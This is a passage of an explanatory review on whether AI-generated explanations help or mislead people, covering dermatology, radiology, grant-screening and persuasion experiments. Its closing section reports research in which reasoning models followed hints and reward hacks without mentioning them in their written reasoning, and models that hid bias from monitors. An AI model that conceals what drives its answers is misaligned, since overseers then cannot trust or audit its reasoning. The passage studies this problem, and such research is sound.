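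Wrong predictions did less harm to clinicians who had used decision-support software at work. Their accuracy fell 9 points and recovered fully when the predictions were hidden. Other clinicians' accuracy fell 12 points and recovered by 3. Experience with such software may teach people how to treat its advice, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and either difference could explain the result.

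A field experiment in lending provides more direct evidence that instructions can help. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. This encouragement addresses the last of the three steps, looking and being willing to disagree. It would not tell a clinician what a bright patch on an X-ray means, and it may work less well on people whose pay gives them a reason not to look.

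## Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors: who is helped by explanations?

The clinicians in the *JAMA* study followed biased models despite their medical training. People without any training now ask AI systems similar questions, for instance by photographing a mole and asking whether it is dangerous. How much an explanation helps may depend on what its reader already knows. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports the main figures from that version, and they match the earlier ones.

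The lay participants had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. After a short lesson on warning signs such as asymmetry and irregular borders, each judged 12 photographs. An image classifier diagnosed every photograph and was right on ten of the 12, close to its normal accuracy. Some participants saw only the classifier's diagnosis and confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a few bullet points written by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI language model that could read images.

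The classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's answer and told it to explain that answer. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so its explanation could match them only by chance. When the classifier was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong diagnosis.

Half the participants answered on their own before they saw the AI's answer and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, though they would have scored 83.3% by copying the AI. The gains and losses in the table, in percentage points, evidently describe this half, because the other participants gave no unaided answer.

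| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every type of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and the language model's text did so most. The evidence that the text and the bare prediction differed in effect is moderate. When Xu and colleagues tested them separately, neither the gain in accuracy from right predictions nor the loss from wrong ones was significantly larger with the text. But the gap in accuracy between right and wrong predictions was 34.5 points with the text and 23.2 points without it, a significant difference.

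Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles. Help from the AI raised accuracy on moles by 11.1 percentage points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. If people behaved the same way at home, the AI would save some of them a needless visit to the doctor, but they would miss about as many melanomas as before.

### When does the explanation do more harm than good?

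The average gain depends on how often the AI is right. With ten right predictions out of 12, the language model's explanation gives

(10/12) × 13.4 − (2/12) × 21.1 ≈ 7.7 points

and the bare prediction gives

(10/12) × 8.6 − (2/12) × 14.6 ≈ 4.7 points

which agrees with the measured 4.8 apart from rounding. A wrong prediction does more damage than a right one does good, so the explanation came out ahead only because the AI was usually right. If p is the share of right predictions and the effects stay fixed, the two kinds of help are equally good when

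13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) = 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

4.8p = 6.5(1 − p)

p = 6.5 / 11.3 ≈ 58%

Below that accuracy, people would do better with the prediction alone than with an explanation added, and best with no AI at all, as the next table shows.

| Accuracy of the AI | Gain from the bare prediction | Gain from the language model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |
| 83.3% | +4.7 | +7.7 |
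| 63% | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| 57.5% | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |

A prediction without an explanation stops being useful to lay people when the AI's accuracy falls to about 63%, and a prediction with an explanation stops being useful at about 61%. By these figures, adding the explanation raises lay people's average score whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth showing to them.

The calculation is rough because it uses estimates with wide margins of error and people might rely less on an AI they often caught making mistakes. The average can also hide harm to a group for whom the AI is often wrong, as with the invented model that did badly on patients over 80. Some errors also do more harm than others. Mistaking a melanoma for something harmless can delay cancer treatment, while the opposite mistake usually leads to a check-up.

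### Why weak explanations still convinced people

Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and for how much it could support a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues counted an explanation as low-quality if its average on either scale was below 3 out of 5. These were the weaker explanations the methods produced, not deliberately bad ones.

When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, the language model's text raised lay people's accuracy about 9 points more than similar images did, and more than 11 points more than heat maps did. When the AI was right and the explanation was good, the methods did not differ significantly. People can apparently see that a heat map is poor, or at least aren't persuaded by it, but a poor paragraph still reads well. Being persuaded improved their accuracy here because the AI was right.

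When the AI was wrong, the text usually described a feature that was partly present or hard to judge, and rarely a made-up symptom. For example, the classifier labeled an unusual but benign mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and participants had just learned to look for it. A dermatologist would know that harmless moles can also be asymmetrical, but a lay person doesn't have that knowledge to weigh against the explanation.

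When the AI was wrong, lay people's confidence also matched their accuracy less well with the language model's explanations than with the other kinds of help. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that Marzyeh Ghassemi, an author of both this study and the "false hope" paper, attributes the lay participants' improvement to greater reliance on the model. She says this reliance helped because the team had trained very good models for the task.

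### Doctors who had little accuracy to lose

The physicians had a much harder task. They looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses, without a patient history or a physical examination. Four diseases, including eczema and the rash of Lyme disease, made up most of the test. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs they saw.

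| Help | Gain in accuracy of first diagnosis | Gain in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +25.8 | +1.8 (not significant) |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +2.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +2.4 (not significant) |
| Language model's explanation | +17.7 | +3.5 |

For physicians, the bare prediction helped most and the language model's explanation least, the reverse of the order for lay people, but the 8.1-point difference between the two was not significant. The order also changed when Xu and colleagues counted an answer as right if any of the three diagnoses was correct. Heat maps then came first, with a gain of 48.8 points against 45.0 for the bare prediction. The safest reading is that explanations added nothing measurable to physicians' accuracy.

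The explanations may have improved physicians' sense of when they were right. Without AI, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, so confidence barely predicted whether a diagnosis was correct. With the language model's explanations, the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. This could matter in practice even if physicians' first diagnoses are no better, because a physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can order a biopsy or refer the patient to a specialist.

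The AI's wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu explains that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the physicians' scores only weakly support it. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can't lose more than 11.5 points, while lay people started at about 70% and could lose far more. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has also overrelied on the AI, but her accuracy stays the same.

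A comparison with 320 medical students avoids part of this problem, because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they gave no right answer on any photograph that the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. But this measure mixes deference with lack of skill. Suppose that a physician ignores the AI completely, has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing any photograph correctly, and sees two that the AI gets wrong. She will miss both, and count as deferential, with probability

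0.885 × 0.885 ≈ 78%

For the same reason, it is unsurprising that deferential lay people did worse than the others before seeing the AI's answers (65.8% against 72.5%). People who are bad at the task are more likely to misjudge the photographs that define the group.

Doctors who start with higher accuracy become less accurate when an AI misleads them, as the clinicians in the *JAMA* study and the radiologists rating mammograms did. Khanna and colleagues report the opposite of the dermatology pattern. Competent participants who were suitably unsure of themselves suffered most when the AI erred, losing 12.4 points, while overconfident novices gained 9.9 points on balance. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, since competent people have more right answers to lose. Expertise seems to protect people only if they know enough about the particular case to recognize wrong advice,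 and few of the physicians could have known enough from a photograph of an unfamiliar rash.

Specialists come closer to meeting that condition. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. The gain was significant, though 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that such explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence compared with conventional AI.

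### Did the AI narrow the gap between skin tones?

Doctors often diagnose skin disease less accurately on dark skin, partly because the signs can look different. Xu and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers to work about equally well on light and dark skin. They used a form of the adversarial training that made a pneumonia detector less dependent on the direction of the X-ray beam. For the melanoma classifier, this reduced the accuracy gap between skin tones from 9.1 to 2.1 points.

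The accuracy gap between light and dark skin was also smaller when people used these classifiers. Lay people were 3.3 points more accurate on light skin without AI and 1.7 points more accurate with it. For physicians, the gap fell from 4.6 points to 2.9. Xu and colleagues describe this as a reduction in disparities, but direct tests of the change were not significant in either group. The comparison also tests the effect of the AI's predictions in general, not of explanations.

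The effect probably depends on how accurate the AI is. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the gap for primary care physicians shrank with an AI that was 84% accurate and grew with one that was 47% accurate. A developer who wants fairer diagnoses therefore has more to gain from making the classifier more accurate than from improving the explanations of an inaccurate one.

### Who should answer first?

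If people accept an explanation because they have no opinion of their own, asking them to form one first might help. The other half of Xu and colleagues' participants could see the AI's advice when they first answered. The researchers then hid the advice and asked them to reconsider, so both halves answered twice.

The order made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final answers for lay people or physicians. Seeing the AI first did seem to increase deference. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, and among physicians who saw the language model's explanations it was 19 points higher. Columbia DBMI presents the 19-point difference as a weakness in physicians' resistance to error. But the 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, with only about 19 in each. After adjustment for other differences, the gap shrank to 12 points, and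 neither that result nor the one for lay people was significant. Xu and colleagues call their findings clear evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but the data, though they point that way, are too weak to establish it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides better evidence for slowing people down. Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision so that the person has to think. Doctors already use versions of it, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. The researchers asked 199 people on Mechanical Turk to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replace it with one that had less carbohydrate but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by estimating how much each would reduce the carbohydrate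 and how similar it would taste. The AI misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs. They had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
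| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but did not remove it, and people with no AI still did much better on meals that the AI got wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

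It is surprising that accuracy on all meals hardly changed when accuracy on a quarter of them rose by 19 points. The missing points must have come from the meals on which the AI was right. There, the table implies an accuracy of

(56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%

with immediate explanations and

(57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

with forcing. So forcing also made people reject some good advice. If these effects stayed fixed, the loss of 5 points would outweigh the gain of 19 once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. The figure is rough, because it comes from rounded averages, but it suggests that forcing suits an AI that errs often, or a task in which following a wrong answer costs much more than ignoring a right one.

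Users may also resist forcing designs, which participants rated as more complex. People tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the system more, so a hospital that chose software by staff preference might pick the version that leaves staff most exposed to its errors. Forcing also seemed to benefit some people more than others. Among those who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

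### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Another experiment found that a language model's explanation helped doctors more than a plain answer did. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description of the patient and one or two scans. The radiologists, who had nearly 14 years of medical experience on average, typed in a diagnosis for each case. One group worked alone, and three others each received advice from GPT-4 in a different format.

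| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

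The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the answer, a significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors recognise when the AI was wrong.

The study's figures only partly support this. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning received a correct diagnosis in one more case out of 20. They also followed wrong diagnoses about as often as colleagues who saw the plain answer. The reasoning seems better at exposing errors only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, which radiologists followed far more often when its first suggestion was wrong. Such a list may give doctors the impression that it covers every possibility.

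Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the advice's format from the effect of its accuracy. Radiologists still did best with step-by-step reasoning after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage was no longer significant when the analysis included only cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. On these cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the plain answer and 77.6% with no AI. This second test is more direct, but it has less power to detect a difference because it uses fewer cases.

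In both the radiology and dermatology experiments, the format of an explanation affected how far people followed an AI, and neither experiment showed that a language model's reasons helped anyone reject wrong answers more often than a plain answer did. The results differ on whether the reasons improve doctors' accuracy. Differences between the explanations may partly explain this. GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis in nearly 200 words and could refer to the patient's history, which the radiologists could check against the case, whereas GPT-4V gave a few bullet points about a photograph to support another model's diagnosis. Another possible cause is that the radiologists were working in their own specialty and the primary care physicians were not.

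The experiments also conflict on timing. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. Doctors can more easily reject wrong advice once they have made up their minds, but they may also ignore correct advice.

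## Written reasons from language models: persuasion and accuracy

In the dermatology study, GPT-4V explained diagnoses that a separate classifier had made. More often, one language model gives both an answer and the reasons for it, as a person would. But those reasons are also generated text, not a measurement of the model's internal workings.

A language model writes one token at a time, selecting each using probabilities it computes from the text so far. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had GPT-4o predict whether a pupil would pass a class, and told it to write "pass" or "fail" before explaining why. Once it had written "fail", that word was part of the text it had to continue, so a convincing case for failure was a likely continuation whether or not the points in it had affected the prediction.

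The model can use its earlier internal computations while it writes, so its reasons may be accurate, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. Unlike written reasons, LIME and SHAP scores are calculated from how the model's output changes when its input changes, though they can also mislead.

### Screening health projects with GPT-4

MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects that address social problems, received more than 2,900 applications in 2025. Reviewing them by hand would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each, according to its white paper *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in the first round of MIT Solve's 2024 global health competition, where screeners decide which proposals deserve a closer look.

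The screeners were 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, sponsors or reviewers) and 156 community screeners without such ties. They judged 48 real proposals against a checklist of criteria, some factual and others calling for opinion. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, GPT-4's verdict alone, or GPT-4's verdict with written reasons.

Screeners with either kind of AI help failed proposals 9 percentage points more often than those without it. Seeing GPT-4's reasons made no significant difference to how often screeners followed it when it passed a proposal or failed one on a factual criterion. But when GPT-4 failed a proposal on a matter of opinion, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they also saw its reasons. The effects were similar for experts and community screeners.

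Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse movements. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule the rejection, especially if they were shown written reasons for it. The researchers saw this as a sign of scrutiny, although people who already doubted a verdict may have looked at it for longer.

### How the conclusions changed

Early accounts of the experiment were fairly favourable to written reasons. *The Future of Decision-Making*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, described verdicts with reasons as particularly effective because the reasons gave the recommendations credibility and context, in effect counting greater compliance as a success.

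The next version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), compared 3,002 decisions by screeners with in-depth assessments by experts. Screeners who saw the AI's verdict, with or without reasons, did better than those working alone. The reasons made screeners more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions more than the verdict alone did. There were also signs that the reasons led screeners to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

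The 2026 version is more critical. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that only verdicts shown without reasons improved decisions. Screeners who also saw reasons followed GPT-4's recommendations more often, especially when it recommended rejection, so they rejected substantially more proposals against the experts' judgement. Lane and colleagues now think that people read the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal, and so miss errors they would otherwise have corrected.

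Neither Wright nor *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the technology company Okoone, gives the size of that increase. Okoone reports that screeners without AI agreed with GPT-4's verdicts, which they had not seen, 54% of the time. With either kind of help, agreement was about 75%. If overall agreement was nearly equal in the two groups that had help, the extra compliance that reasons produced must have been mostly in rejections.

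An accuracy figure can hide such a shift. Suppose experts would advance 50 of 100 proposals. One group of screeners wrongly rejects 10 and wrongly advances 15, while a second group wrongly rejects 17 and wrongly advances 8. Both groups agree with the experts on 75 proposals, but the second rejects seven more good proposals. Reviewers in the next round can still reject a weak proposal that was advanced, but they never see the ones the screeners rejected.

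Every version of the study found that AI advice sways screeners. The finding about quality is less settled, because the 2025 and 2026 papers drew different conclusions from the same experiment about whether verdicts with reasons improved quality compared with using no AI. Quality was also measured against the judgement of a small panel, which had four experts according to Okoone, and nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded. MIT Solve later used an AI screening tool, which it says halved screening time while maintaining quality. It also warns that persuasive reasons may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas.

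### Does a more persuasive style matter?

If reasons work by persuading, more persuasive ones should do more harm. Marusich and colleagues tested this on 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether pupils would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether people in old US census data earned more than a certain amount. For each person, participants saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only this, while the others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

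Contrary to the researchers' predictions, a more persuasive style did not increase reliance or reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, and only neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI. Persuasive explanations came close to doing so, and extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put readers off. Avoiding sales talk is therefore not enough to prevent increased reliance, since matter-of-fact explanations can cause it.

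Explanations made participants rely more on an AI that was usually right, but did not improve their accuracy. Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason and found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out only if explanations raise the rate of following wrong predictions more than twice as much as the rate of following right ones. The experiment can't confirm that the balance was this exact. If both rates had risen by 5 points, accuracy would have improved by only 2 points, which a study of this size could easily miss. The analysis was also exploratory, and participants received a flat $5, so mistakes did not reduce their pay.

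Of the people who saw only the AI's prediction, 30% scored higher than the AI, as did 31% of those who saw a neutral explanation. The share was lower among people who saw a persuasive explanation (23%) or an extremely persuasive one (24%), but this difference could also be due to chance.

### Picture puzzles and law questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the value of written reasons depends on the task. They began with picture puzzles that involve working out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choosing the missing panel. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heat map.

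The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing the explanation then made them more confident but not more accurate, with accuracy staying about the same at 48.8%. Their confidence on a five-point scale hardly changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues then gave different kinds of help to separate groups of 20 students working on picture puzzles and reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. They chose ten items for each task so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students earned money for every correct answer. In the table, correcting the AI means rejecting its wrong answer and finding the right one.

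| Task and help | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, answer with AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, answer with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law, answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Law, answer with expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
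| Law, answer with AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, students who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer corrected 30 of the 80 wrong answers they were given, while students who read explanations corrected 13 of 80. These counts are small, and the overall test across all types of help narrowly missed significance (p = .055). The explanations also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas the probabilities came from a network specialised in such puzzles, whose errors may have been easier to spot. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups with AI help, and all of them did far better than students working alone, whose accuracy was 24.6%.

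On the law questions, GPT-5's explanations clearly helped students most, and were the only kind that raised their accuracy above the AI's own 60%. With them, students followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, while explanations in the other experiments usually improved one at the expense of the other. Students still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

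The gain in accuracy is well supported, since it was significant against each of the other kinds of help. The gain in corrections is less certain, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error in one of the two. Their students also all had a background in science or engineering, and may be better than most people at following an argument step by step.

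### Can the reader check the reasons?

Explanations may help when the reader can check them, which could account for these mixed results. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Examining the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people mostly just accepted the AI's answer. Vasconcelos, a researcher interviewed for the article, argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

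An invented case shows the trade-off. A worker earns $1 for each right answer and values her time at 20 cents a minute. The AI is wrong in 20% of cases, and by checking she would catch and correct half of its errors. Checking an answer is therefore worth

0.20 × 0.5 × $1 = 10 cents

If checking the answer takes two minutes, it costs her 40 cents, and she is better off accepting the answer without checking. A good explanation that cuts the check to 15 seconds lowers the cost to 5 cents, which makes checking worthwhile. On this view, overreliance is often a reasonable way to save effort, and both higher pay for accuracy and simpler explanations should reduce it.

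The law questions fit the proposal well. Everything needed to judge the argument is in the question, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. A reader checking a written explanation of a picture puzzle has to translate sentences about shapes back into the picture, which may be nearly as hard as solving the puzzle. The MIT Solve results also fit the proposal. When GPT-4 gave reasons, its verdicts had no more influence on screeners' judgments of factual criteria, which they could check in the application, but considerably more on matters of opinion, where they had nothing to check the reasons against.

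Readers need to be able to judge how much the evidence in an explanation proves, as well as check that it is accurate. A participant in Marusich and colleagues' experiment could see in the table that a pupil studied for five to ten hours a week, as the explanation said, but not whether pupils who study that much usually pass. Lay people who read that a mole was asymmetrical also had real evidence but no way to judge how much it proved.

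Explanations don't always help, even when the reader can check every step. Bansal and colleagues found that expert-written explanations of the law questions did not significantly improve accuracy. These explanations also helped much less than GPT-5's in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, although readers could inspect the experts' arguments just as easily. GPT-5's explanations may have been more complete, or its arguments for wrong answers may have had more visible gaps, but the experiment was not designed to test either possibility.

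These comparisons also involve different tasks and different AIs, so something other than checkability could explain the results. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), because they varied the explanations but kept the task the same. In their experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can use sources to check an answer elsewhere, and they can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. Developers can supply sources on purpose, but contradictions help only when the model happens to make them.

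Another way to give readers something to check is to present the case against an answer as well as the case for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured this with a rate it calls false trust:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

People judged more of the AI's answers correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation. False trust was very high with one type of explanation, which apparently gave only points in the answer's favour, and lowest when people saw both merits and demerits. A low rate does not by itself mean good judgement. If an AI is right 60% of the time, someone who accepts every answer has a false trust of 40%. She could reduce that to zero by accepting only the one answer she is certain of, but she would then get little help from the AI. Bansal and colleagues had also tried explanations that argued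 for the AI's second choice, which did not significantly improve accuracy.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A reader can check whether an argument is sound without knowing whether it played any part in the model's answer. If she only wants the right answer to a law question, an unfaithful explanation may be as useful to her as a faithful one. But an auditor checking whether a model is biased or cheating needs to know what produced the answer.

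Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an explanation added afterwards, because the reasoning is already in the text when the model produces the answer and can affect it. But the answer can still depend on things the reasoning doesn't mention.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced its answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had probably caused the change. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint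 in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%.

They also trained models in artificial settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that the scoring rewarded. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions. In most of the settings, the models mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, so an engineer checking their reasoning for reward hacking would nearly always have missed it.

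The questions may make written reasoning look worse than it is on harder problems. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. If a problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps, the steps have to appear in the text. Both models also date from early 2025, but later evidence is no more reassuring. Models that screened résumés in 2026 favoured some groups without mentioning this in their reasoning, and OpenAI has found a newer model's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

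The hint experiment works because the researchers know what they changed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) extends the idea to unexpected behaviour that researchers did not deliberately cause. An investigator looks into why a language model behaves this way, writes an explanation, and tests specific edits to the prompt. In one case, a model misstated the range of a code function. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it made this mistake, so the names were part of the cause.

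The researchers turn these tests into claims that a given edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they exclude the doubtful cases in between. For instance, if the model made the mistake in 80% of runs with the original names and 20% with the new ones, the claim about the names would be true. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

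The researchers use only the measured effects of the edits as the standard of truth, not the investigator's explanations. They often find the explanations compelling but expect many to be partly wrong or to miss important causes.
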